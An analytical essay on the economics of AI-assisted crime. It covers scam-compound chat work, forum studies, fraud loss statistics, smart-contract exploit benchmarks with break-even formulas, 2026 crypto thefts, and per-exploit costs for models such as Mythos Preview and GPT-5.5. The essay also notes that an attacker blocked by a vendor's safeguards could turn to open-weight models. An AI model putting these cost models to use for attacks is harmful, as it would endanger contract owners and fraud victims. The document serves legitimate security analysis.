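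Real operations were using AI more cautiously. In 34 interviews from late 2024 onward, every insider described using ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. Nobody reported that AI ran the whole relationship. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than API use. Gangs keep the price of this labor down by force, so replacing it with AI would not save them money.

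That obstacle may already be gone. If the price of a fixed AI capability falls by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, the models that gangs found too expensive in mid-2025 would have cost between a tenth and a fiftieth as much by the end of 2026. If price was the reason gangs kept human chat workers, they should now be replacing them. If they aren't, they have another reason, such as the workers' debts to the compounds or a reluctance to change a profitable system.

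### What criminals write about AI

Online discussions among criminals provide a different kind of evidence. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for AI terms. They found 97,895 threads started between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and December 2025, used software to group them by topic, and read 3,203 closely.

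A language model had picked out 2,603 of those threads as discussions of AI coding. The researchers drew the other 600 at random, half of them spread across topics. The random threads were essential because the model's selection was mostly long conversations about programming and missed more common uses of AI.

They found early use of AI mainly in schemes that already relied on high volume and low profit per item. Forum members generated articles for ad-funded websites, ran social media bots and wrote e-books to sell. Some used AI in romance scams or to simulate sexual chats with paying customers. The smaller schemes typically earned a few hundred dollars a week, and most still needed a good deal of human editing.

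AI had done little to disrupt the market for skill. Experienced programmers saved time with coding assistants, but beginners struggled to correct the models' mistakes and found ready-made criminal scripts more useful. Hughes and colleagues extended the data to July 2026 and found that using Claude for general programming had become widespread. Many members then complained that they had finished projects with AI but could not make money from them.

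Some forum members also thought AI was shrinking the supply of victims, because people had become more suspicious of automated messages and some lonely people now talked to chatbots instead. These are impressions rather than measurements. If they are right, q falls as cheap messages spread, and an attacker who assumes today's conversion rate will hold after everyone has automated will overestimate the profit.

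In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) examined how much fraudsters discuss AI at each stage of fraud. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities on Dread, a forum on the anonymous Tor network, covering February 2018 to January 2026. They assigned each community to one of six stages and searched for 32 AI-related expressions. Of the 1,102 posts and comments that mentioned AI, 682 came from the hacking community. Three came from the execution stage, where fraudsters act against banks, and five came from the extraction stage, where they launder the proceeds.

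There are only eight mentions partly because the two stages are small, with under 5% of all the posts and comments. If their members had mentioned AI as often as the average Dread user, there would have been about 52 mentions. Leaving out the hacking community, which raises the average a great deal, the expected number is about 24. The actual count is therefore three to six times lower than expected.

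The data for the execution stage also come from a single community about banks, so the count does not measure how often scammers send AI-written messages. It leaves out anyone who uses AI without naming it in a post and includes anyone who posts a joke about ChatGPT.

Forum posts can miss the most important users. Both studies cover public forums, where beginners are common and professional gangs have little reason to explain their methods. In the interviews from scam compounds, every insider asked about AI reported using ChatGPT daily, which shows how much forum studies can leave out. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had brought major gains, somebody would be selling tools or guides on the forums, as happened with earlier criminal services. This is a good argument about tools that small operators would buy, but a weaker one about a gang that employs its own AI specialists and has nothing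 to gain from selling their work.

### Complaints, losses and industry claims

Official loss figures don't depend on what criminals choose to discuss. According to Sundriyal and colleagues, the FBI received over 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with reported losses of more than $893 million. For comparison, they put US losses from all cyber-enabled crime in 2024 at $16.6 billion, and consumer fraud losses that year at $12.5 billion. The FBI's report is annual, so there is no comparable total for 2026 yet.

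The AI figure averages about $40,000 per complaint, roughly 300 times the $136 payoff that Heiding and colleagues assumed. People who lose large sums are probably more likely to complain, so the average loss across all victims is likely to be lower. Still, a long investment scam and a stolen password are too different for one payoff figure to cover both.

The FBI total counts the whole loss in each case, including money that the same scammer would have stolen without AI. It also depends on someone recognizing that AI was involved, which most victims would have trouble doing. In the romance-scam trial, nearly all the volunteers who began to doubt the AI partner eventually decided that it was human. The true number of cases involving AI could therefore be much higher than 22,000, and the extra losses due to AI could be far lower than $893 million.

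The earlier trend makes it even harder to isolate AI's effect. Phishing complaints to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, and ChatGPT was available for only the last 13 months of that period. A further rise after 2023 would not by itself be evidence that AI was responsible.

Scams that use AI could earn several times more than other scams, as industry reports sometimes claim, without AI causing the difference. In a hypothetical market, 20 large gangs each earn $1 million a year, 80 small ones each earn $100,000, and AI has no effect on anyone's income. If 15 of the large gangs and five of the small ones use AI, the AI users earn $775,000 on average and the others about $156,000. The AI users earn about five times as much only because the large gangs are more likely to use AI.

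There is some reason to think this happened. The gangs that Gressel and colleagues studied already had software teams and AI specialists, while many small operators on the forums got little out of AI. Hughes and colleagues also warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. A fairer test would follow the same gangs before and after they started using AI, and compare them with similar gangs that had not yet started. Until someone publishes such a comparison, a claim of several times more income is not an estimate of uplift.

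### Cashing out

Cashing out means turning stolen money, card details or account access into funds that a criminal can spend without being traced. Criminals often do this by moving money through other people's bank accounts or through services that mix cryptocurrency from many sources. If a gang can launder only a limited amount, cashing out becomes the bottleneck step, and more victims do not increase the gang's income.

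Suppose a group can safely cash out 20 payments a week. If 10% of its emails get a click and 2.35% of those clicks bring in money, it needs to send about 8,500 emails a week, which cost $340 at the German trial's prices. Sending ten times as many would cost $3,400 and the group could still cash out only 20 payments, so it would do better to spend the extra money on laundering.

Cheap messages can still help such a group by letting it choose richer victims. Romance scammers already ask about jobs, family and investments in the first few conversations and drop people who seem too poor or too skeptical. If AI handled the early conversations, a gang could screen many more people and pass only the wealthiest to its senior staff. The number of successful scams would stay the same, but each would do more harm.

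Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that gangs give the final stage only to their most skilled people, because one mistake can waste weeks of work. These senior staff have to judge the victim's mood, invent reasons for delays, run the fake platform and move the money. They may let the victim withdraw real money at first to make the platform look legitimate, which adds a cost and delays the payoff. The platform itself is cheap, since one trafficking survivor had heard that a copy cost little more than $200.

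There is some indirect support from Dread. Posts in its laundering community drew a median of four comments, the most for any stage, compared with two in the community about banks. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that laundering draws more discussion because each case needs its own plan, depending on where the money came from, which country it is going to and how long the criminal can wait. A mistake can also get the money frozen or expose its owner. But the researchers could not rule out that members of a small community reply to each other more often.

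AI may eventually ease this bottleneck. Forum members already discuss using fake images and video to pass the identity checks on online accounts, and the same method could help launderers open bank accounts. If AI ever finds substantial operational use in this kind of fraud, Sundriyal and colleagues expect it to appear first in laundering. So far, Hughes and colleagues have found no market on the forums for AI services that automate cashing out.

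## Smart contracts: thefts priced to the dollar

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, the shared public ledger behind a cryptocurrency. Smart contracts hold money and move it according to fixed rules. People use them to trade, lend and borrow without a bank, which is called decentralized finance, or DeFi. Much of the code is public and no employee approves the payments, so a thief who finds a flaw can often take the money immediately.

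The main gap in the phishing estimates was that researchers could count clicks but not payments. For smart contracts, they can estimate revenue by copying a blockchain onto a private computer, letting an AI model attack a contract there, and counting the coins it takes. The API bill gives the cost. These figures leave out laundering, the risk of arrest, and competition from other attackers, who are absent from the private copy.

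### Repeating past thefts

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 smart contracts that attackers robbed between 2020 and 2025. They built it in a joint project of Anthropic and MATS, a research training program. They left out thefts that relied on stolen keys (the secret codes that authorize payments) or social engineering (tricking people into giving access).

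For each contract, the model gets the source code, a copy of the blockchain from a chosen past moment, and an hour to write and test an attack. It succeeds if its balance rises by at least 0.1 of the blockchain's own coin. The researchers converted the gains into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft. The model starts with a million coins, which a real thief would have to own or borrow. Thieves can often borrow through a flash loan, which they take out and repay within a single transaction, so the test probably leaves out only a small cost.

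Ten models, with eight tries at each contract, together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts and took $550.1 million. But their training data could have included accounts of many of these thefts. A fairer test used 34 contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 together exploited 19 of them and took up to $4.6 million.

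Two flaws accounted for 92% of that sum. The other 17 brought in about $370,000, an average of $22,000 each. GPT-5 took $1.12 million from the most valuable flaw. Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million from it, nearly all of its $3.7 million total, because it looked for every pool of money the flaw exposed. Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful link between the complexity of a contract's code and how much thieves took from it. The amount taken depended on how much money the contract held, so a model's total depends heavily on whether it can exploit one of the few contracts that hold a lot.

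This also affects the study's best-known result, that revenue had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year. Total revenue rose 920-fold, from $5,000 to $4.6 million. The share of contracts robbed rose 28-fold, from 2% to 56%, and the average theft grew about 33-fold. Without the two richest flaws, and assuming the earliest model had exploited neither, the total would have risen about 74-fold, doubling about every two months.

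### Searching for new flaws

The benchmark can't show whether attacks would be profitable, because all its contracts have known flaws and a real thief would also have to pay to search contracts without flaws. The researchers therefore ran GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 on 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. They selected these from 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain over six months, keeping those that issued a standard type of token, had public source code, had traded in the previous month and had at least $1,000 available on exchanges.

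Both models found two zero-days, flaws unknown to anyone who could fix them, and their simulated attacks stole $3,694. One pass with GPT-5, the cheaper model, cost $3,476, or $1.22 a contract. On average, each flaw cost $1,738 to find and brought in $1,847, a profit of $109.

The whole scan made a profit of $218. At the $62 an hour that Heiding and colleagues assumed for an engineer in their phishing estimate, that would pay for three and a half hours of work on the system. Two finds are too few to estimate the cost per find precisely. If finds occur at random, the 95% interval for the underlying cost runs from about $480 to $14,000. A second scan of similar contracts would have about a 40% chance of finding fewer than two flaws, in which case it would probably lose money.

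In the first of the two contracts, a function meant only to display a user's rewards also credited the user with extra tokens, because the developers had left out a keyword that makes a function read-only. The flaw was worth about $2,500 in October 2025, but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available to take. While the researchers were arranging a rescue, an anonymous volunteer independently recovered the funds and returned them to their owners. In the second contract, anyone could claim fees that belonged to a token's creator. Four days after the model found this flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

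So other people found both flaws at around the same time. This is good evidence that the flaws were real and that an AI agent could compete with the people who hunt for them. But it also makes the $109 profit look fragile. If someone else gets to half of such flaws before the thief does, the expected revenue from the scan is $1,847, against a token bill of $3,476.

Xiao and colleagues expected costs to fall, partly because an attacker could filter out more of the contracts with no vulnerabilities. They also found that the median number of tokens per successful exploit had fallen by about 70% over four generations of Claude models. If the total cost fell by that much, the same scan would make a profit of about $2,650. However, they measured that drop on successful exploits, and nearly all of the cost came from contracts where the model found nothing. A better model might give up on those contracts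 sooner or search them for longer.

### How much a theft must bring in

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) calculates a break-even value for this kind of scanning. Their system, A1, gives a model six tools and up to five attempts at an exploit, with feedback after each failure. Six models using A1 reproduced 26 of 36 past thefts and took $9.33 million.

One theft, from a project called Uranium, accounted for $8.59 million of this, and the other 25 came to about $740,000. To check whether the models were relying on memory, the researchers removed all the functions from some contracts and asked again. Three of the six models still confidently named Uranium's flaw, so they had probably read about it.

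The break-even calculation does not depend on that total. It assumes that an attacker and a defender scan the same contracts with the same system, and that each gets there first half the time:

attacker's expected profit per scan = ρV/2 − c

ρ is the share of contracts with an exploitable flaw, V is what a theft brings in, and c is the cost of a scan. With ρ at 0.1% and c at $3, the attacker breaks even when V is $6,000 (2 × $3 / 0.001). The defender is a freelancer who reports flaws for a reward, or bug bounty, worth 10% of V, and so needs flaws worth $60,000. If only 0.01% of contracts have a flaw, both figures are ten times higher. A $100,000 theft would pay for about 33,000 more scans, whereas the bounty for the same flaw would pay for 3,300.

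The $6,000 figure is probably too low for A1 itself. The formula assumes that the system can exploit every flawed contract it scans, but its best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in only 54% of runs. Allowing for that raises the break-even value to about $11,000. An average o3-pro run also cost $3.59 rather than $3, which would raise it further.

The assumed flaw rate looks more reasonable. Two finds in 2,849 contracts is a rate of 0.07%, although those contracts had passed several filters. At that rate and $1.22 a scan, an attacker who loses half the races needs an average theft of about $3,500 to break even, nearly twice what GPT-5's finds were worth on average.

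Bounties may be much less than 10% of what a thief could take. *EVOPOC* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that found 16 new flaws that the projects confirmed or fixed. This helped to secure $70.6 million and earned $2,900 in bounties. The $70.6 million may include money that no thief could have reached, but $2,900 would be a 10% reward only if all the flaws together were worth $29,000 to a thief.

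A contract's owner is better placed than a bounty hunter, because the owner can scan before putting the contract online, when there is no race, and avoids the whole loss instead of earning a tenth of it. On the same assumptions, the owner's scan pays for itself once V reaches $3,000, half the attacker's figure. The tenfold disadvantage applies to bounty hunters, not to defense in general. But small contracts often have no owner monitoring them. In the scan of 2,849 contracts, the developers of one flawed contract never replied to the researchers, and the other flawed contract had no contact details.

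### Time to payoff

The general break-even formula discounts delayed proceeds, but the discount has little effect here. At a 20% yearly return, waiting a week raises the break-even value by about 0.35%. Delay matters more because somebody else may empty the contract first, which lowers the probability of success.

Gervais and Zhou estimated this effect from past thefts. They replayed each exploit at earlier points in the blockchain's history to find when it would first have worked. The attack window is the time from that point until the real theft, and they could measure it for 19 thefts. They paired windows with A1's running times at random, 100,000 times for each model and delay, and counted how often A1 would have finished before the real thief.

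Their abstract gives a success probability of 86–89% with immediate detection, falling to 6–21% after a week's delay. However, the first range counts only whether A1 finishes in time, while the second also requires a working exploit. If both require a working exploit, the probability falls from 14–47% to 6–21%, depending on the model.

The table shows the results for o3-pro. Dividing the published probabilities by the model's 54% success rate gives the share of runs that finish in time. The last column uses $3 a scan and a flaw rate of 0.1%. It also uses the measured probability that the attacker wins a race, instead of assuming the attacker wins half of them.

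| Delay before scanning | Finishes in time | Finishes in time with a working exploit | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 46.5% | $6,500 |
| 1 hour | 84% | 45.3% | $6,600 |
| 6 hours | 70% | 38.1% | $7,900 |
| 1 day | 50% | 27.0% | $11,100 |
| 1 week | 39% | 21.0% | $14,300 |

Most of what a thief loses by delaying is lost on the first day. Waiting another week after that adds relatively little to the loss, because flaws that survive the first day often stay open much longer.

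The evidence for this curve is thin. The results for the faster models are consistent with a sample of 18 thefts, in which A1 beats the real thief 16 times if it starts at once, nine times if it starts a day later and seven times if it starts a week later. (The paper reports that half the windows lasted more than 24 days, but its delay figures fit a median of 24 hours.) The thefts also date from 2021 to 2025, and Gervais and Zhou warn that past windows would no longer apply if attackers had A1 too. With more scanners, flaws would presumably be found sooner and each hour of delay would cost more.

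The paper is also inconsistent about longer delays. According to its text, o3-pro remains profitable after 30 days if 0.1% of contracts have flaws, but according to a figure caption the rate must be 0.6%. The caption is more plausible, because the profit model counts at most $20,000 per theft. At a 0.1% flaw rate, a scan that starts a week late therefore earns no more than $4.20 on average, which is less than the $6.59 cost of an average o3-pro run, including the model's $3 of overhead.

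Scanning contracts before they hold money is expensive too. At $1.22 each, scanning all 9.4 million contracts in Xiao and colleagues' initial pool would have cost about $11.5 million. Their filters reduced the cost to $3,476, partly by selecting contracts that already had traders and money. By then, other thieves can see the money as well. An attacker could find a flaw early and wait for the contract to accumulate money, but might lose it all to a thief who takes a smaller amount sooner.

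After the theft, the thief still has to launder the coins, which adds another delay. *Crypto Hacks H1 2026* (Sypalo and Syrotin, 2026) found that the average time before a hack became public had fallen from 37.2 hours to 17.7. Exchanges can start looking for the stolen coins once they know about the theft, so thieves now have less time to launder them before the search begins.

### Newer models

In May 2026, Anthropic tested newer models on 12 contracts whose thefts became known after January 1, 2026. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulation, about $15 million more than the next-best model. The paper estimates that revenue doubled every 0.7 months for models since Opus 4.5. It gives the earlier doubling time as 1.1 months, rather than the 1.3 that the original study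 reported.

The $35 million is not directly comparable with the earlier $4.6 million, because the contracts are different and may have held more money. A few contracts again accounted for much of the difference between models. Only Mythos Preview could steal from the Makina contract, and only Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 could steal from the Truebit contract. Since Mythos Preview succeeded on every contract, a later model could raise the total only by taking more money from them. The update gives no costs and does not repeat the search for unknown flaws, so there is no figure for the newer models to compare with the $109 profit from 2025.

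The new results are stronger evidence about ability. Even models that could find a flaw had often failed to exploit it. In an example from Liang and colleagues, GPT-5 with an ordinary prompt recognized a pricing flaw in all five runs but never produced a working exploit. With a structured library of known flaws and attack methods, it succeeded in four of five runs. Their full system reproduced 85 of 88 past attacks. By mid-2026, a thief with a strong model or a good library could probably exploit most flaws of the kinds seen before. The thief would still have to find a flawed contract with money in it before anyone else did.

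### What thieves took in 2026

The doubling times describe how much models could take from a fixed set of flawed contracts. Xiao and colleagues did not predict that real thefts would grow at the same rate, and they expected the trend to level off. Comparing the trend with real thefts is still useful, because a reader could easily take "exploit revenue doubles every 1.3 months" as a forecast of losses.

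TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* gives the most useful breakdown. The company, which traces stolen cryptocurrency, counted 207 hacks in the first half of 2026, up from 83 a year earlier, but the amount stolen fell from $2.3 billion to $972 million. Exploits of smart contract code made up 125 of the hacks. About 15% of the hacks were compromises of infrastructure and operations, mainly the theft of keys, and these took about 76% of the money. One case of physical coercion took another $24 million. That leaves at most about $210 million for the code exploits, or $35 million a month.

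If thefts through code flaws had doubled every 1.3 months, they would have grown more than 50-fold between the middle of that period and mid-November. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports figures from the security firm CertiK that put all November losses at $268.2 million. Wallet breaches accounted for $207.6 million, leaving $60.6 million for every other kind of theft, less than double the $35 million a month in the first half. The two firms define their categories differently, and $35 million is an upper limit. But even if code exploits took only a third of that in the first half, the rise would be about fivefold.

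Thefts could not have kept growing at the benchmark's rate in any case. Doubling every 1.3 months means a 600-fold rise in a year. That would take thefts from $210 million to about $126 billion per half-year, more than the $111 billion Gervais and Zhou give as the total held in DeFi contracts.

The number of thefts fits the cost estimates better than the amount stolen does. Cheaper searching for vulnerabilities should lead to more thefts from small contracts, as Carlini and colleagues predicted for obscure software, and TRM Labs found a record number of hacks, with a median loss of about $219,000. However, TRM Labs attributes the rise to the growing number of contracts and tokens to attack. It doesn't give the rate of thefts per contract, which would help to separate the effect of cheaper searching from that of having more targets.

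Its median is also far above the break-even values of a few thousand dollars. If AI has made thefts of that size worthwhile, many may never appear on a public list of hacks. A $1,000 theft like the one from the scanned contract would be easy to miss.

### Why the totals differ

Firms disagree about the 2026 totals because they count different incidents. The table compares reports on the first half of the year.

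| Source of the count | Incidents | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs | 207 | $972 million |
| Blockaid | 212 | about $1.1 billion |
| Global Ledger | 224 | about $1.32 billion |

Blockaid's figures come from Unchained. Sypalo and Syrotin wrote the Global Ledger report. The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026) cites Immunefi for the same two figures that TRM Labs reports. Because both numbers match exactly, the two firms may share data, so Immunefi's figures probably don't count as independent confirmation.

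Growth rates are even less reliable than totals. Unchained reports that Blockaid verified 3.4 times as many incidents in six months as in all of 2025. That implies about 62 incidents in 2025, but TRM Labs counted 83 in the first half of that year. Part of Blockaid's increase may come from wider coverage. For the third quarter, EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026) gives one tally of 268 incidents totaling $1.28 billion and another of 107 incidents totaling $1.18 billion. The dollar totals are close because a few large thefts make up most of the money and every firm includes them.

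### Stolen keys and fake interviews

In October, a single theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance exceeded all the others that year combined. The security firm PeckShield put losses at $6.48 billion for October, almost all of it from Binance, and $268.8 million for November, according to CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026). Adding these to the figures for the first three quarters gives roughly $9 billion for the year through November, about 70% of it from Binance.

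The Binance hackers stole the money through engineers' computers, without needing a flaw in a smart contract. They used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to compromise two engineers' computers, then drained the money through a third engineer's, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), which relies on the exchange's own account. Martin (2026), in *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds*, adds that Binance found no evidence of a leaked private key. The hackers could apparently submit withdrawals from inside the company.

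This attack also had a very different time to payoff. It began in June and paid off on October 29, when the attackers moved the money out in about 20 minutes. The next day, Binance said it had frozen just under half of it. As an illustration, if 100 people had worked on the attack full time for five months at $10,000 a month each, their labor would have cost $5 million, less than 0.2% of the roughly $3.3 billion that remained unfrozen. Cheaper labor would hardly have changed whether such an attack was worth trying. The attackers' main difficulties were getting access and then keeping the money.

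The largest theft in November also seems to have started with access rather than a flaw in contract code. CoinLab reports that thieves got in through a service provider and took about $133 million from the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, though the bank had not confirmed the amount. SCONE-bench and A1 exclude attacks that need stolen keys or inside access, so their cost estimates do not cover the thefts that took most of the money in 2026.

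### How firmly anyone has established AI use

The most prominent claims about AI concern two thefts in April 2026, of about $285 million from Drift Protocol and $292 million from KelpDAO. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) cites TRM Labs as saying that the attackers "appear to have used" AI to choose targets and design exploits. The stated reason is that the thefts were much more sophisticated than earlier ones, which is weak evidence because a skilled state group could also have improved by hiring people or spending more time. In its half-year report, TRM Labs links both thefts to North Korea and describes them as sophisticated infrastructure compromises, but does not mention AI.

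In the Binance case, the evidence that AI played a part is firmer because it comes from the victim's investigation. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools during the attack. They reached the tool after breaking in, so its use is not evidence that AI found the way in or that cheap models made the attack affordable. *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack* (Matthews, 2026) reports that TRM Labs has "high confidence" that a North Korean group was responsible, but that judgment does not address whether the group used AI.

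Investigators have no comparable evidence of whether AI was used in the many smaller code exploits. A blockchain records every transaction in an attack but not whether a person or a model wrote it. The attacker who took $1,000 four days after GPT-5 found the same flaw could have used an AI agent, an older scanning program or neither. Blockaid predicts that AI-related exploits will probably increase in the coming months, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026*. Testing that prediction would take seized computers, records from AI providers or confessions, and investigators have none of these for most thefts.

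## Software flaws: the falling price of finding and exploiting them

An attacker can steal money directly through a flaw in a smart contract, but to profit from a flaw in a web browser or an operating system, they usually have to sell it, claim a bug bounty or use it in a break-in. Most researchers have therefore estimated only what it costs to find a flaw or to write an exploit for one. Their estimates range from about $4 to $20,000, partly because some count a single successful run and others count every run.

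### Early estimates

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 descriptions of 15 publicly known flaws, mostly in web applications, and had it attack test copies of the software. A run cost $3.52 in tokens on average and 40% of runs succeeded, so each successful exploit cost $8.80 on average. They estimated that a human expert would cost $25, for half an hour's work at $50 an hour.

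The $8.80 includes failed runs, but not the work of setting up the software and checking by hand whether each attack worked. The $25 for the expert is a rough guess. Its wage comes from *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024), which assumed that a security analyst earns $100,000 a year, and it assumes that the expert never fails.

GPT-4 also depended on the descriptions. Given five attempts at each of the 15 flaws, it exploited 13 with a description but only one without. The runs were about equally long, so the tokens cost roughly $260 in total whether GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws or one. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024) reported a lower cost, $24.40 per exploit, when several agents worked together on flaws they had to find themselves. It estimated the human cost at $75, again using an assumed working time.

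Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, compared token costs with money that companies had actually paid. They collected 40 flaws in 25 software projects, each of which had earned someone a bounty of between $10 and $30,485. Agents had up to three attempts at each task and no hint of what the flaw was. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with the model o3, found five flaws worth $3,720 and used $123 of tokens, including its failures. (The paper labels its costs "per task", but given its limits on the length of a run, they are only plausible as totals for all 40 tasks.)

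Each find therefore cost about $25 in tokens and was worth $744 on average. But every project contained a flaw that someone had already found, and preparing a task took the researchers up to tens of hours. Ten hours on each of the 40 tasks, at $50 an hour, would cost $20,000. A bounty hunter could skip some of that work, such as writing the software that graded the agents, but would have to correspond with the company about each report, which can take weeks or months. The results also depended heavily on the choice of agent, since a simpler one built on the same o3 model used $368 of tokens and found nothing.

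### Claude Mythos and the 2026 benchmarks

In 2025, Carlini and colleagues thought models were unlikely, at least for the time being, to improve the sophisticated attacks of well-funded groups. Less than a year later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's new model had, within hours, written exploits that professional testers said would have taken them weeks.

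The researchers' best-known cost figure comes from OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash OpenBSD machines remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but the researchers had made a thousand runs, for just under $20,000 in total, because they couldn't know in advance which one would succeed. The search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 findings and all were equally useful, each cost about $500. If only the most serious one was useful to an attacker, it cost nearly $20,000.

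These figures exclude the cost of labor. Anthropic hired security experts to check its reports before sending them to the software's developers. The experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, so a criminal might not need to hire any. A search can also fail to produce what the attacker wants. Several thousand runs on the Linux kernel, the operating system's core, produced exploits that required an account on the machine, but none that worked over a network. If each run cost about $20, as in the OpenBSD search, 3,000 runs would cost about $60,000.

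Exploiting a flaw that developers have already patched is more predictable, because the patch shows roughly where the flaw was. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview 21 Windows security patches and three attempts at each. It produced eight exploits that would give an attacker full control of a computer they could already access as an ordinary user. The eight cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

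Two benchmarks measure the same skill on more flaws. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. It gives the models the patches and leaves the usual defenses on. With three attempts at each flaw, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41. An attempt cost $204 on average, so each exploited flaw cost about $1,400, including failed attempts. For one flaw, all three attempts succeeded, at a median cost of $43. GPT-5.5, using OpenAI's own coding software, exploited that same flaw in a run costing $17.80, but this was its only success, and all its attempts in that setup cost about $1,200 in total.

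Spending more did not always help. When Lee and Brumley's software prompted Mythos Preview during a run to keep going or wrap up, the average cost rose to $299 and the number of exploited flaws fell to 16. Each exploited flaw then cost about $2,300.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 898 known flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. The models received a description of each flaw and an input that triggered it. With standard defenses off, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 flaws. Its successful runs cost $23 on average, but including the failed runs brought the cost to $259 per success. When the researchers repeated the successful attacks with the defenses on, only 21 still worked. An attacker who couldn't tell in advance which attacks would work would therefore pay about $1,500 per success with the defenses on.

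Even that figure assumes that OpenAI's normal safeguards don't block the attacker. With those safeguards on, GPT-5.5 made no progress toward an exploit. An attacker could use an open-weight model instead, but each successful exploit may still be expensive. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost only $6.39 per flaw attempted but exploited just four flaws, so each success cost about $1,400.

The table compares these estimates. None of them includes human checking or the work of setting up the tests.

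| Estimate | One run | Per success, counting all runs | What the model received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 | $3.52 (average) | $8.80 | Description of the flaw |
| BountyBench, Codex with o3 | about $1 (average) | $25 | Software with a known flaw |
| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD | under $50 (successful) | about $500 to $20,000 | Source code |
| Mythos Preview on Windows | not reported | about $2,000 | Patch |
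| ExploitBench, Mythos Preview | $204 (average) | about $1,400 | Patch |
| ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 | $23 (successful) | $259, or about $1,500 with defenses on | Description and triggering input |

By November 2026, exploiting flaws with a newer open-weight model appeared to be much cheaper. In *DoGNAVY-Exploit*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had several copies of GLM-5.2 work in parallel on 225 flaws from ExploitGym. The model copies exploited 79, at an average cost of $4.80 per flaw attempted. The paper reports about 19 exploits per $1,000, or $53 each, after counting every untried flaw as a failure.

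However, the team's security experts chose the 225 flaws. Their system exploited 74% of the kernel flaws it tried, while GPT-5.5 exploited 11% of all the kernel flaws in the benchmark. Better software may explain part of that gap, but the experts probably also picked easier flaws. Counting the rest as failures does not fully correct for this, because the calculation still assumes that attempting a harder flaw would cost only $4.80.

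Newer models do not always lower the cost per success either. The same paper's figures imply that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $436 per success on ExploitGym, compared with $239 for GPT-5.5. Sol exploited more than twice as many flaws, and the additional ones were probably harder. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, also found that Sol's cost per success was similar to GPT-5.5's or slightly higher. Attackers who want the newest ability can pay as much as before even as the price of a fixed ability falls.

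### One browser flaw, tested repeatedly

Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* tracks the price of finding a single flaw over time. Xint tested seven publicly available models on a critical zero-day in V8 that was not in their training data. In the earliest test, the best model worked for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding the flaw. Models still could not find it in May 2026, but one found it for $43 in July, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

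The result is a curve of cost against date, although the $350 is not really a point on it, because a model spent that much without succeeding. The two later points show a tenfold fall in about two months. Even falling 75-fold a year, the rate Roodman and Bye gave for the newest abilities, a price would only halve in that time. So the newer model probably also needed much less work to find the flaw, or the September run was lucky.

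One flaw is too small a sample to tell which. If the September model finds the flaw in only one run out of five, its cost per success is $21 rather than $4.24. A tenfold fall every two months would mean a millionfold fall in a year, so the trend can't be projected very far. Xint sells AI-powered searches for flaws, so it benefits if customers believe attackers can now do the same for a few dollars. Its test covers only finding the flaw, while the ExploitBench figures are for exploiting one.

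### Knowing where to look

Researchers who know that a flaw exists can point the model at the right program, or even the right file. An attacker has to search for the flaw, as in the scan of smart contracts. Suppose one of a program's 1,000 files contains a serious flaw, and searching each file costs $4.24. Finding the flaw would cost about $2,100 on average with a model that never misses, and more with a model that finds it only some of the time.

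Even a small hint can help AI agents find flaws. When Zhang and colleagues told their eight agents which category of flaw to look for, the total bounty value of the flaws the agents found rose from $9,700 to $18,705.

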